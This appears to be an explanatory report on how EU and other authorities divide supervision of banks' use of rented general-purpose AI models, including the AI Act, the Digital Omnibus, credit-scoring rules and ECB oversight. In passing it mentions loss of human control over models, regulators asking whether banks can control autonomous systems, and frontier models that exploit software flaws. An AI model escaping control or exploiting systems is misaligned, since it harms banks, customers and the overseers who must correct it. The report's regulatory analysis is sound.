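# Who supervises a general-purpose AI model once a bank uses it

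## What is there to supervise when a bank builds on a general-purpose model?

Banks have relied on statistical models for decades to price loans, spot stolen cards and work out how much capital they need. They mostly built those models themselves from their own records, and their supervisors learned to inspect them. A general-purpose model is an AI model trained for many tasks, such as a large language model (some official documents use the term "foundation model"). A few technology companies make the ones that other firms build on, and a bank usually rents one rather than building its own. The bank adds instructions and its own data to make an AI system, meaning a working product such as a credit-scoring tool or a chatbot, but the most important part of that product, the model, belongs to another company.

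Bank supervisors license and inspect banks and can punish them, but they have much weaker powers, if any, over the company that trained the model. AI regulators, where they exist, look at the model or the product instead, often without much experience of lending.

Suppose a large bank in the euro area rents one model from an outside company, reaches it through a cloud service and uses it for three things. The lending department gives the model an applicant's payslips and account statements, and the model returns a score for how likely that person is to repay. The fraud team's existing software flags far more suspicious payments than the staff can check, so the model sorts the flags with the worst first. A chatbot in the bank's app runs on the same model and answers customers' investment questions, such as whether a bond fund is safer than shares.

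### From the model maker to the customer

The model's maker decides what data to train it on, how to tune it afterwards so that it follows instructions, and which tests it must pass before release. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. With most commercial models, nobody further down the chain can inspect the weights or had a say in them. A bank can inspect them if it downloads a model whose maker publishes the weights and runs it on its own machines, but it still inherits the results of the maker's training.

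The maker also decides when a new version replaces an old one. A bank's software calls the model by name over a network. Some names refer to whichever version is newest, so the model can change suddenly. Others refer to a dated version, which stays the same until the maker retires it. The bank must then move to a newer version and repeat its tests.

The cloud vendor comes next and runs the model on its servers. It decides which versions to offer and for how long, where the processing happens, which filters to put in front of the model and what to keep in its logs. Sometimes the vendor is also the model's maker, and sometimes the bank has a contract with the vendor but none with the maker. A software company may also be involved. If the bank buys a finished fraud tool, for example, it has to ask which model the tool uses.

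A bank can buy an AI product off the shelf, have an outside supplier build it to order, customise a supplier's product itself or develop its own. In its *Risk Assessment Questionnaire* (2026), the European Banking Authority, the EU agency that writes common standards for banks, asked 85 banks which of these they did for each AI product. The bank in the example customises a supplier's product. It writes the prompts, the standing instructions that go to the model with every request. It may pay for fine-tuning, which is further training on the bank's own examples and produces an adjusted copy of the model. It also decides which cases a member of staff must review.

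The bank also sets the decision threshold, which shows how the links interact. Suppose the model scores applicants from 0 to 100 and the bank lends to anyone with 60 or more. The maker doesn't know this threshold, and the bank can change it in an afternoon. If a new version of the model scores everyone three points lower, the bank will turn away applicants whom the old version would have scored 60, 61 or 62. Someone who checked only the bank's settings would not find the cause, because the bank hasn't changed them.

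The customer decides least. An applicant chooses what to submit and whether to accept the offer, and may not know that a language model was involved. Customers can complain, and complaints are one of the few ways that information from them reaches the companies further up the chain.

### What each kind of supervisor is for

A prudential supervisor checks that a bank can absorb losses, pay its depositors and keep running. The European Central Bank (ECB) does this for the largest euro-area banks. The loan scores matter to it because wrong scores produce bad loans, and the cloud vendor matters because an outage could stop the bank's work. Pedro Machado sits on the ECB's Supervisory Board, which prepares its decisions on banks. In *Technology is neutral, governance is not*, a speech to a banking technology conference, Machado (2026) described the ECB's position: "We do not supervise technologies.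 We supervise how banks apply technologies."

Conduct supervisors check that a bank treats its customers fairly. The investment chatbot falls mostly to them, because an answer that amounts to personal advice creates duties, above all that the advice suit the customer. Some countries assign conduct and soundness to separate institutions. In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, supervises banks' soundness, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how the same banks treat customers. In the euro area, the ECB has no general conduct role, and national authorities supervise conduct.

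Data protection authorities enforce the rules on personal data, whoever holds it. They would ask whether the bank may lawfully send payslips to an outside model, and whether an applicant refused by a machine can have a person review the case. AI regulators oversee the technology as a product on the market, across all industries. In the EU, the AI Act divides that job between the European Commission's AI Office and national authorities. Britain, the United States and Singapore have no AI regulator that covers all industries.

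One refusal can concern all four supervisors. Suppose the model marks down income from part-time work, and the bank refuses credit to a creditworthy woman who works three days a week. The prudential supervisor would be concerned that the bank measured the risk badly. Machado made this point about bias in general, which becomes a prudential matter once it leads a bank to misprice risk. The conduct supervisor would be concerned with the customer's grievance, the data protection authority with an automated decision about a person, and the AI regulator with a scoring system that may not meet its standards. Three of the four would begin their inquiries at the bank.

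A bank stays responsible for work that it outsources. In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has governed how financial firms manage technology risk since January 2025. Under DORA, a bank that hires a technology supplier remains fully responsible for its own legal obligations. The European Banking Authority's *Risk Assessment Report* (2026) confirms that DORA's requirements on suppliers, incident reporting and resilience testing cover banks' use of AI systems.

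In practice, this means a bank cannot refer its supervisor to the vendor. It must analyse the risks of the arrangement before signing and keep track of subcontractors behind services that support its important functions. Machado also wants banks to have tested fallback options for the cloud services that support those functions. When supervisors worry about the technology, they write to the banks. The ECB required every bank it supervises to submit a plan by the end of October 2026 for the risks created by frontier AI models, the most capable ones. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, reported for Reuters that three top US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were asking banks whether they used Chinese-developed technology and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems.

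There is a good case for the rule, because the bank chose the supplier, earns the income and has the contract with the customer. Without the rule, a bank could shed its duties by contracting them out. But the rule makes the bank responsible for a model it has limited means of supervising. Machado argued that a bank does not truly control a model if it cannot explain the model's behaviour in terms that help it make decisions. In the same speech he observed that generative AI often rests on large general-purpose models that are not fully transparent to their users. These remarks are in tension, though they don't quite contradict each other. A bank can learn a good deal about a model by running thousands of past applications through it and comparing the scores with what the borrowers went on to do, but it can't learn this way why the maker's next version scores the same applications differently.

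### How many banks, and how few suppliers

The newest figures come from the ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), a paper of 9 November for the euro area's finance ministers. More than 90% of the banks the ECB supervises use AI tools, and 85% use generative AI, the kind that produces text or code. The ECB did not state how many banks these figures cover, but its data collection for 2024 covered 110. In February Machado had given "more than 85%" for AI of any kind, so generative AI alone is now about as common as he reported all AI to be then.

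The EBA's *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025), a September factsheet that gives no sample size, found that 92% of EU banks used AI and the other 8% were testing or discussing it. Of the banks surveyed, 55% used general-purpose models or AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) in processes that involve consumers. The most common uses included detecting fraud, helping call-centre staff and giving customers guidance through chatbots and voice assistants.

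These figures are all shares of banks, so a bank whose legal team summarises contracts with a chatbot counts as much as one that relies on a model's output to make loans. Most use still seems closer to the first kind. According to Machado, banks increasingly use generative AI for IT operations, legal and document work, and support for customers and front-line staff. Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, said in a speech that most current uses involve limited autonomy, though agents are starting to take on more discretion (The Brussels Times, *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*, 2026).

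The bank in the example is ahead of its peers in using a general-purpose model to score loans. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops that supervisors held with 13 banks already using AI for credit scoring or fraud detection. These banks had generally developed their models in house, though they often ran them on outside cloud servers. They mainly used decision trees, which sort cases by a series of simple questions about, say, income and past arrears. The sample is small, and the supervisors warned against generalising from it. None of the 13 banks let a model keep learning once it was in use, because they wanted it stable enough to audit. A bank can freeze a decision tree it owns, but it can only ask the maker of a rented model to do the same, and the freeze lasts only as long as the maker keeps that version available.

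The best figures on suppliers are British, and they are getting old. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey it ran with the FCA and published that November, covered financial firms, not only banks. It found that 75% of firms used AI. Outside suppliers had implemented a third of the uses that firms reported, and foundation models made up 17% of them. According to a law firm's digest, CMS's *BoE/FCA*, the three most-named suppliers accounted for 73% of the cloud suppliers that firms reported, 44% of the model suppliers and 33% of the data suppliers.

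Those percentages count mentions, not money or volume of use. The 44% covers models of every sort, and most of the uses in the survey did not involve a foundation model. Concentration is probably higher among general-purpose models alone. The Bank and the FCA scheduled a fourth survey for 2026, as Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) reported in April.

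The closest EU evidence on banks' dependence on AI models comes from a question about where their technology suppliers are based. About 80% of the banks that answered the EBA's spring 2026 questionnaire saw risks or challenges in depending on technology suppliers from outside the European Economic Area, and most of those banks had at least partly dealt with them, according to the EBA. The question covered software, cloud and hardware of all kinds, not just AI models.

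The Financial Stability Board (FSB), through which the G20 countries' financial authorities coordinate, reported in October 2025 that its members were still at an "early stage" of tracking AI in finance, according to Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025). A lack of data made dependence on outside suppliers one of the hardest things for them to track. In June 2026, the FSB proposed 12 sound practices for financial firms that use AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026). The first four concern governance inside the firm, including the role of its directors and senior managers.

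### Faults that start in the model

A model-level failure is a fault that starts in the general-purpose model, not in how one bank set it up or used it. The three-point drop in loan scores after an update would be one if the new version had become worse at judging repayment. If the bank had set its threshold at 80 by mistake, the fault would be the bank's. An outage at the cloud vendor interrupts access to the model but isn't a fault in it.

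A new version of a model may do better on every test the maker ran and still handle the bank's old prompt badly, because the bank worded that prompt to suit the previous version's quirks. The maker and the bank could then dispute whether the fault began in the model or in the prompt, and they have opposite interests in the answer. The bank's best evidence would come from running the same past applications through both versions, which it can do only while the old one is still available. Even then, the bank would learn that the scores had changed, but only the maker could trace the reason back to training.

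These faults concern supervisors, and not just one bank and its lawyers, because other firms rent the same model. An ECB study published in November, Weistroffer (2026), *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry*, examined this problem. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the study concluded that two firms can share a risk through a common technology even if one uses it for lending and the other for managing investments. Inside the example bank, one bad update could distort the loan scores, push real fraud down the queue and spoil the chatbot's answers in the same week. Three departments would each see what looked like a separate problem. A bank across the border might see its own loan scores slip and blame the economy. A supervisor of both banks could connect these problems, provided it knew that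 the banks used the same model, but data on such dependencies are thin.

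## Which authority does the EU AI Act put in charge?

The EU AI Act assigns AI models and the systems built on them to different authorities. The bank in the example uses one rented model for its loan scores, fraud queue and chatbot. The European Commission supervises the model's maker, while a national authority supervises the systems the bank has built on it. Which national authority that is, and how much it has to check, depends on what each system does and which company counts as its provider.

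In July 2026 the EU amended the 2024 Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Omnibus appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It moved supervision of some systems from national authorities to the Commission, and it postponed the strict rules for credit scoring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The lawmakers said they delayed the rules because technical standards and many of the national authorities were late. As a result, the Commission can already fine the maker of the bank's model, but nobody can yet enforce the Act's rules on loan scores against the bank.

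### Models go to Brussels, most systems stay national

Under Article 88, the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models and enforces the rules on them. It works through the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. A national authority that suspects a fault in a model can ask the Commission to use its powers, but cannot bring its own case against the maker under the rules for these models.

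For AI systems, each member state must have at least one market surveillance authority. The term comes from product safety law, where such authorities check toys and machines already on sale. According to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a research note for the European Parliament, these authorities can request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines after a system has reached the market. The provider of a credit-scoring system does its own assessment and doesn't need outside approval before launch.

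Under Article 74(6), when a bank or other financial firm sells, launches or uses a high-risk system in direct connection with its financial services, the national authority that already supervises the firm is also the market surveillance authority. CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* argues that it is no longer possible to regulate banking without regulating how banks use AI, so central banks should do the job. The rule does not cover a bank's software for ranking job applicants. That software is also high-risk, but hiring is not a financial service, so a different authority would check it.

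Article 74(7) allows a member state to depart from this default and name another authority for banks in appropriate circumstances, provided that the authorities coordinate. The default gives the job to a national authority rather than the ECB, even for the large banks that the ECB supervises directly. In its opinion on the draft Omnibus, the ECB (2026) called close coordination with the national authorities essential.

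The Omnibus then added an exception. Under the new Article 75(1), the Commission's AI Office alone supervises a system built on a general-purpose model if the same company, or two companies in the same group, developed both. One example is a chat assistant from the company that trained its underlying model. The Commission already supervises the model, and the lawmakers wanted one authority for both the model and the system.

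Financial institutions are partly exempt from this exception. If a bank trained its own general-purpose model and built a credit-scoring system on it, the national financial supervisor would still supervise the scoring system, and the AI Office would supervise only the model. But the exemption covers systems only "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)", and Article 74(6) covers only high-risk ones. Read literally, this means the AI Office would supervise an ordinary customer chatbot that a bank built on its own model. Few banks train general-purpose models, so this may never matter much.

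### Which national authorities have the job

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, and many missed the date. According to *Who Oversees AI in the EU* (2025), 13 had not announced their choices a week before the deadline, and 21 had not submitted an implementing law. Marcelin reported that by March 2026 the Commission's public list of national contact points had entries for eight of the 27 countries.

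Germany's new implementing law makes BaFin, the federal financial supervisor, the authority for banks, according to McDermott's *AI in the Financial Sector* (2026). The law firm says BaFin's new task covers AI systems "used in connection with regulated financial activities". This is wider than Article 74(6), which covers only high-risk systems, so BaFin may supervise the bank's chatbot as well.

Italy and Ireland also chose their existing financial supervisors. Italy's Law 132 of September 2025 confirms the Bank of Italy and the securities and insurance supervisors in the role that Article 74(6) describes. That month, Ireland's government put the Central Bank of Ireland on its list of authorities.

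The best-known documents for the other three countries are plans, and the final laws may differ. The French government proposed in September 2025 that the ACPR, the banking and insurance supervisor attached to the Banque de France, should check credit scoring. Spain's draft AI law of March 2025 would give that task to the Bank of Spain. In the Netherlands, the data protection authority and the digital infrastructure inspectorate advised the government in November 2024 to leave finance to the central bank, which already supervises soundness, and the Authority for the Financial Markets, which already supervises conduct.

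All six countries have therefore followed the default or proposed to, and none has planned to use Article 74(7) to move banks away from their usual supervisors. Governments' choices have varied more outside finance. Some planned new central bodies and others used existing ones, such as data protection authorities, according to Clyde & Co's *Preparing for enforcement* (2025).

This arrangement helps the bank, which deals with officials who are familiar with bank lending. It works less well when credit scores at two banks in different countries become less accurate after the same model update. BaFin would check the German bank's system and the Bank of Italy would check the Italian bank's, but the AI Office supervises the model they share.

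### What the AI Office checks in a model

The rules for models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission has had the power to enforce them only since 2 August 2026, according to its guidance for model providers. Makers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

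Article 53 sets out the duties of makers of general-purpose models. They must write technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model, keep it up to date, and give it to the AI Office on request. They must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training material. Makers of open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties. Article 53 does not require makers to ask permission before releasing a new version.

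Article 55 adds duties for the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the Commission can add others. The makers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the models against theft and attack.

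The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, shows what this means in detail. Makers may sign it and use it to demonstrate that they comply, though the Omnibus's preamble describes such codes as having "limited legal effect". The Code names four systemic risks that every signatory must examine:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
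- help with cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

Lending bias is not one of the four systemic risks. It could still count as one, because signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the Act's preamble mentions harmful bias and discrimination among the things models can cause. But the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models, with effects that can spread at scale. Marking down applicants who work part-time doesn't require such capabilities, since a simple statistical model from the 1990s could do it.

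The AI Office has one way to examine bias in any general-purpose AI model. The technical documentation must describe, where applicable, the maker's methods for detecting biases in its data. If a bank's model gives a low score to a woman who works three days a week, the AI Office could ask whether the maker looked for such biases and documented how. Fining the maker for the score itself would be much harder, because Article 53 does not require a model to be fair to borrowers.

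Banks' shared dependence on a few models fits no better, even though bank supervisors and the AI Act both use the term "systemic risk". To a bank supervisor, it means that trouble at one firm can bring down others, while in the Act it means a danger that comes with a very capable model. The meanings overlap somewhat, because the Act's definition includes a significant impact on the EU market due to a model's reach, and Marcelin gave harm to economic security as an example. An AI Office official could argue that a model behind half of Europe's loan decisions meets that description. But the Code doesn't direct makers to count the banks that rely on their models, so a model could pass every test in the Code and still leave forty banks with the same blind spot.

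### How a bank becomes the provider

The Act places most duties for high-risk systems on the provider. The provider must manage the system's risks, check the quality of the data, write technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. Before launch, it must also assess whether the system meets the requirements. A deployer has fewer duties. It must follow the provider's instructions, have competent staff oversee the system and, for credit scoring, assess the effects on people's fundamental rights. A bank that uses a rented model for credit scoring will often be both the deployer and the provider.

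The ordinary definition of a provider already covers many banks. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act, a provider is a company that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name, including for its own use. The bank in the example takes a general model, adds its own prompt and threshold, feeds it payslips and gets a loan score, which is hard to describe as anything but developing a system.

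Under Article 25(1), anyone who changes the intended purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk becomes the provider of the resulting system. The article expressly includes general-purpose systems, so it can cover a bank that develops nothing itself and only finds a new use for an existing product. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, gives the example of a company that licenses a general chat system and writes a prompt template to rank job applicants from their CVs. That use makes the company the provider of a high-risk system, even if it alters nothing inside the chat system. The same reasoning applies to a bank that uses such a system to assess loan applicants from their bank statements.

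Article 25(1) also applies to a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system. It applies to a company that puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system too, unless a contract allocates the duties differently. These provisions take effect for credit scoring on 2 December 2027, together with the other high-risk rules.

When a bank becomes the provider in this way, the original provider is no longer the provider of that system. It must still help the bank with documents, known weaknesses and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system. That gives providers a reason to write such a ban into their terms. A separate paragraph of the same article requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to have a written agreement on assistance. Since the Omnibus, an authority can fine a company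 that breaks either rule.

Under the Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, a general clause excluding high-risk uses is not enough if the maker's marketing promotes them, according to ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). DLA Piper (2026) thought this might set a high bar, since many makers advertise their products for recruitment and decisions in public services. A maker that demonstrates credit scoring in a sales pitch but forbids it in its terms could therefore be the provider of a high-risk system.

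The hardest cases involve staff who use a general assistant informally. Suppose a loan officer pastes an applicant's statements into a chat assistant that the bank gives every employee. Schnurr found the equivalent case in a personnel department unclear, and warned that a low threshold would turn many deployers into providers. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) place a similar tool in public benefits outside the high-risk rules. It only summarises medical reports for an official, who must read the relevant material before deciding, so it performs a narrow preparatory task. Summarising bank statements looks similar, but asking the assistant whether the applicant seems likely to repay does not, because the assistant would then be evaluating the person.

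Fine-tuning a model could make the bank a model provider and so bring it under the AI Office itself, but this is unlikely. Under the Commission's guidelines for model providers, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company doesn't know that figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for the most capable models and a third of 10^23 for others. Few modifications should reach that level, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. Training a model further on some thousands of past loans would fall far below it. Even a bank that exceeded the threshold would have to document only its own changes, according to *General-purpose AI models*, a commentary by the law firm CMS.

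### Loan scores, fraud alerts and investment questions

Annex III of the Act lists the uses that count as high-risk. Point 5(b) covers systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness or establishing their credit score, except systems for detecting financial fraud. The bank's loan-scoring tool falls within this point. Under the draft guidelines, creditworthiness means a person's ability and willingness to repay, and a score can be a number, a ranking or a label. The tool would therefore still be covered if the bank replaced its 0 to 100 scale with "good", "fair" and "poor". According to ADVANT Nctm, having a person review the output isn't enough to avoid the high-risk classification either.

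The draft sets some surprising limits on which credit systems count as high-risk. Systems for company loans don't, since point 5(b) concerns people. Nor does a tool that only sets the interest rate, even if it uses a credit score, but a tool that both assesses the borrower and sets the rate does. The Commission also proposes to treat holiday loans, premium credit cards and borrowing to buy shares as non-essential, so a system used only for those products would not be high-risk. A system for mortgages or ordinary consumer loans would be. A system that handles both essential and non-essential products is high-risk unless the provider proves otherwise.

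A system that only calculates how much capital a bank needs is not high-risk, but it becomes high-risk if it also decides who gets a loan. The classification therefore depends on whether the bank has one system or several, which the Commission leaves to a case-by-case assessment of hardware, software, aims and interfaces. Because the Act applies the high-risk label to the system, one rented model can be part of a high-risk system and several ordinary ones at the same time.

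The fraud queue is outside the high-risk list. It ranks suspicious payments and doesn't assess anyone's ability to repay, so point 5(b) probably doesn't cover it and it doesn't need the fraud exception. The exception matters more in lending, for a tool that spots forged payslips or altered bank statements in loan applications. Such a tool stays outside the list if its main purpose is detecting fraud, even when its findings are used in the loan decision. The exception doesn't cover tools against money laundering, but they are usually outside the list anyway because they don't assess credit. William Fry's *High risk AI in financial services* reaches the same conclusion.

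The bank's design therefore affects how much of its system is high-risk. If the bank uses the model to check a payslip for forgery and score the applicant in a single step, the whole system is high-risk because it evaluates creditworthiness. If it builds two separate tools, only the scoring tool is high-risk. Splitting them is legitimate, but a forgery checker that rejects genuine payslips can lead to a customer being refused a loan, just as a bad score can.

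Investment advice isn't on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. The draft guidelines exclude tools that assess whether a product suits a customer from point 5(b), as long as the tools play no part in judging creditworthiness. The guidelines also don't count buying shares and bonds as an essential service. A customer could lose more from a chatbot's bad investment advice than from a refused overdraft, but the Act requires little for the chatbot beyond making clear to customers that they are talking to a machine. The duties that matter most come from investment law, and the conduct supervisor enforces them.

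Article 74(6) covers only high-risk systems, so the financial supervisor doesn't automatically get the job of checking whether the chatbot identifies itself. Unless a country goes beyond the article, the general market surveillance authority would make that check. Under the AI Act, the bank in the example could therefore have a financial supervisor for its loan scores, a telecoms or digital regulator for its chatbot, and the AI Office for the model.

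### If the model's maker sells the scoring tool

Suppose the company that trained the model also sells a finished credit-scoring system, and the bank buys it and uses it as instructed. Article 75(1) applies because the same company developed both the model and the system. The carve-out for financial institutions doesn't apply because the company isn't one. The AI Office would therefore supervise the company as provider of the system.

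The AI Office would check the tool itself, but not how the bank uses it. Under the last sentence of Article 75(1), the AI Office supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same group as the provider. The Omnibus's preamble adds that other deployers "should remain subject to national supervision and enforcement", so the national financial supervisor would check whether the bank uses the tool properly.

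This is an interpretation of the text. The preamble confirms the general split between providers and outside deployers, but it doesn't mention a bank that buys a scoring tool. The table uses the same interpretation for other ways a bank can get such a tool. In every case, the AI Office also supervises the model's maker with regard to the model itself.

| How the bank gets its scoring tool | Provider of the tool | Authority over the provider | Authority over the bank's use |
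|---|---|---|---|
| Builds it on a rented model | The bank | National financial supervisor | National financial supervisor |
| Buys it from a software company that rents the model | The software company | Probably the national financial supervisor | National financial supervisor |
| Buys it from the model's maker | The maker | AI Office | National financial supervisor |
| Buys it from the maker and puts its own name on it | The bank, unless a contract provides otherwise | National financial supervisor | National financial supervisor |
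| Trains the model and builds the tool itself | The bank | National financial supervisor | National financial supervisor |

The software company's supervisor is the least certain. Article 74(6) applies to high-risk systems that financial institutions use, whoever made them, which suggests the financial supervisor could examine the software company's tool. But a financial supervisor might reasonably hesitate to investigate a firm it doesn't license, particularly one in another country.

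The fourth row is odd because whether the AI Office or a financial supervisor examines the tool depends on its label, even if the maker's version and the rebranded version have identical code. A bank could rebrand a tool to get a supervisor it already knows, but it would take on all of the provider's duties.

Split supervision will be awkward when something goes wrong. Suppose the part-time worker had instead been refused by a tool that the bank bought from the model's maker. A supervisor such as BaFin could examine whether the bank's staff oversaw the tool and followed the instructions. If it suspected that the tool itself was at fault, it would have to send a reasoned request to the AI Office through Germany's national contact point. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act. If it does, it can order access to the system, enter business premises in the EU and impose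 daily penalties on a company that refuses to cooperate. In the meantime, the tool could keep refusing people every day, and the bank's supervisor could press only the bank to stop using it.

The maker must report serious incidents with such a tool to the AI Office, which passes the information to the market surveillance authority in the country where the maker or its legal representative is based. If the representative is in Dublin and the bank is in Frankfurt, the information goes to the Irish authority. The AI Office could also inform BaFin, but this provision doesn't require it to.

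### Tools already in use in December 2027

Under Article 111(2), credit-scoring systems that were on the market or in service before 2 December 2027, when the high-risk rules start to apply to them, are exempt from those rules until their design changes significantly. Some commentaries from before the Omnibus, including ADVANT Nctm's, give the old date of 2 August 2026. The exemption covers both provider and deployer, and it has no end date for private firms. It doesn't affect the bank's duties under banking or data protection law.

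A bank that launches its loan-scoring tool in June 2027 can run it for years without meeting the Act's requirements, provided it does not significantly change the design. If the bank rents the model behind the tool, it may not be able to avoid such a change. Suppose the maker retires that model version in March 2028, and the bank moves to the newer version but keeps the same prompt, inputs and threshold. Whether the tool must then meet the requirements depends on whether replacing the model counts as a significant change in design.

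The Omnibus's preamble favours a strict answer. Under it, the exemption continues "as long as the design of that high-risk AI system remains unchanged", and any significant change after the date brings in all the duties, including the assessment. The model does the scoring in this tool, so replacing it changes the most important part. A bank would struggle to justify treating the replacement of one decision tree with another as maintenance.

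However, Article 111(2) refers to "significant" changes, and the bank has not redesigned anything. Makers replace their models often. If each replacement ended the exemption, it would be of little use to banks that rent a model but very useful to a bank that owns an old one. That would be a strange result for a rule meant to spare firms from redoing finished work.

Schnurr considered almost the same event, in which a vendor replaces the model inside a high-risk recruitment system and significantly affects its accuracy, but applied a different test. For systems that already comply with the Act, the issue is whether the change is a "substantial modification", and Schnurr's answer depends partly on whether the provider foresaw it in its original assessment. A bank launching a new tool in 2028 could prepare for this by describing expected version changes in advance and setting limits on how far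 the scores may move. An exempt tool never had such an assessment to compare the new version with. Schnurr listed this kind of replacement among the cases on which regulators should give guidance.

Banks that use their own models to calculate capital need their supervisor's approval for a "material change" to those models. The Commission's draft guidelines treat the definition of that term as relevant to whether a credit-scoring system has changed significantly. Banks and their supervisors already know the definition, but it measures change partly by the effect on a bank's capital requirement, so it can miss effects on what the AI Act is meant to protect. A new model version might refuse loans to a quite different set of people while hardly changing the total risk of the loan book. The definition also suits banks with approved capital models better than a bank whose scores come from a rented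 language model that has never been used to calculate capital.

To argue that the exemption survives, the bank could run past applications through both versions, as it would in a dispute with the maker. It has a respectable case if nearly everyone gets the same decision, but a weak one if the people just above the threshold are now refused. Until the Commission or a court settles the matter, a cautious bank should assume that a new model version ends the exemption. The maker may therefore determine when the bank has to comply with the AI Act by choosing when to retire the old version.

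## Where do AI rules and banking supervision overlap in Europe?

Bank supervisors already want to know how the bank in the example manages its suppliers, who answers for its loan-scoring tool and whether the scores predict repayment. From December 2027, a national market surveillance authority will ask some of the same questions under the AI Act, but for a different purpose and with different powers. The ECB supervises the euro area's large banks but has no part in enforcing the Act, so those banks will deal with two separate institutions.

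### What bank supervisors already examine

Banking law gives the ECB no specific power over AI models. The ECB examines them as part of its usual supervision of large banks, which covers areas such as technology, governance and capital. National supervisors do much the same at smaller banks.

In its supervisory priorities for 2026 to 2028, the ECB (2025) reported that operational and technology risk still got the worst average scores in its annual review of each bank. It planned on-site inspections of cybersecurity and supplier management, and a study of how selected banks would cope if a major cloud provider failed. It also planned to review how banks manage IT changes, which are often the main cause of unplanned downtime. These changes include moving to a new version of a rented AI model.

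The ECB has also used its powers over technology to deal with attacks that AI makes easier. It demanded plans from banks for the cybersecurity risks of frontier AI, according to Ara's *The ECB demands of European banks a plan to protect themselves* (2026). Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's Supervisory Board, wrote to the banks' chief executives about models such as Anthropic's Mythos. A&O Shearman's *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026) notes that BaFin had repeatedly warned that such models can find and exploit software flaws at unprecedented speed.

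Machado said supervisors keep finding that banks split responsibility for AI between IT, data scientists, business departments and control staff, with nobody clearly accountable for the result. In the example bank, the lending department might own the threshold, the data team the prompt and the IT department the connection to the model. If the scores went wrong, each could blame the others. Machado wants banks to name who is accountable, have senior managers oversee important uses, and give risk managers and auditors the means to challenge them. Supervisors also expect banks to keep checking a model after launch, because its performance can drift as the data change.

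The ECB is still working out its expectations for generative AI specifically. It planned workshops with selected banks to learn how they use it and to prepare for later reviews. But it doesn't need special AI rules to act on a weakness in a bank's controls. It can set a deadline for the bank to fix the weakness, and take binding measures or impose sanctions if the bank falls short.

Banking supervision controls models most strongly when banks use them to work out how much capital they need, meaning their own funds that absorb losses. A bank can base this amount on standard percentages in the law or use an internal model that estimates the risk of its own loans. For each group of borrowers, the model estimates the probability of default and the share of the loan that the bank would lose. Multiplying these by the amount owed gives the expected loss. For a €10,000 loan with a 2% probability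 of default and a 45% loss after default, the expected loss is 0.02 × 0.45 × €10,000 = €90. The capital requirement covers losses well above the expected level but depends heavily on the same estimates, so a model that underestimates borrowers' risk leaves the bank with too little capital.

A bank needs permission to use an internal model to calculate its capital requirements. The ECB (2025) explains in its guide to internal models how it decides whether a bank qualifies. The July 2025 version has a new section on machine learning. According to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes revised guide to internal models* (2025), the section is meant to ensure that such models are explainable enough and perform well enough to justify their complexity. The capital rules also apply to models that a bank buys from a vendor. A rented language model would have difficulty meeting these expectations, since the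 bank can't see how its maker trained it.

### How the ECB sees the AI Act

The *Opinion of the European Central Bank of 13 March 2026* (2026) is the fullest account of where the ECB thinks its responsibilities end. The ECB issued it on its own initiative while lawmakers were debating the Omnibus. It described its mandate as limited to the prudential supervision of banks. Market surveillance authorities are responsible for assessing whether AI systems conform to the Act, identifying breaches and enforcing the rules. The ECB understood the draft Omnibus to give it no new duties, and it saw no need to apply the Act in its own supervision.

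It then said that bank supervisors generally "will not or cannot review requirements and pursue breaches under the AI Act", because their mandate and priorities differ from those of market surveillance authorities. "Cannot" applies to the ECB. National supervisors such as BaFin, which are also market surveillance authorities, can pursue a breach, but only in that role and with the powers it gives them.

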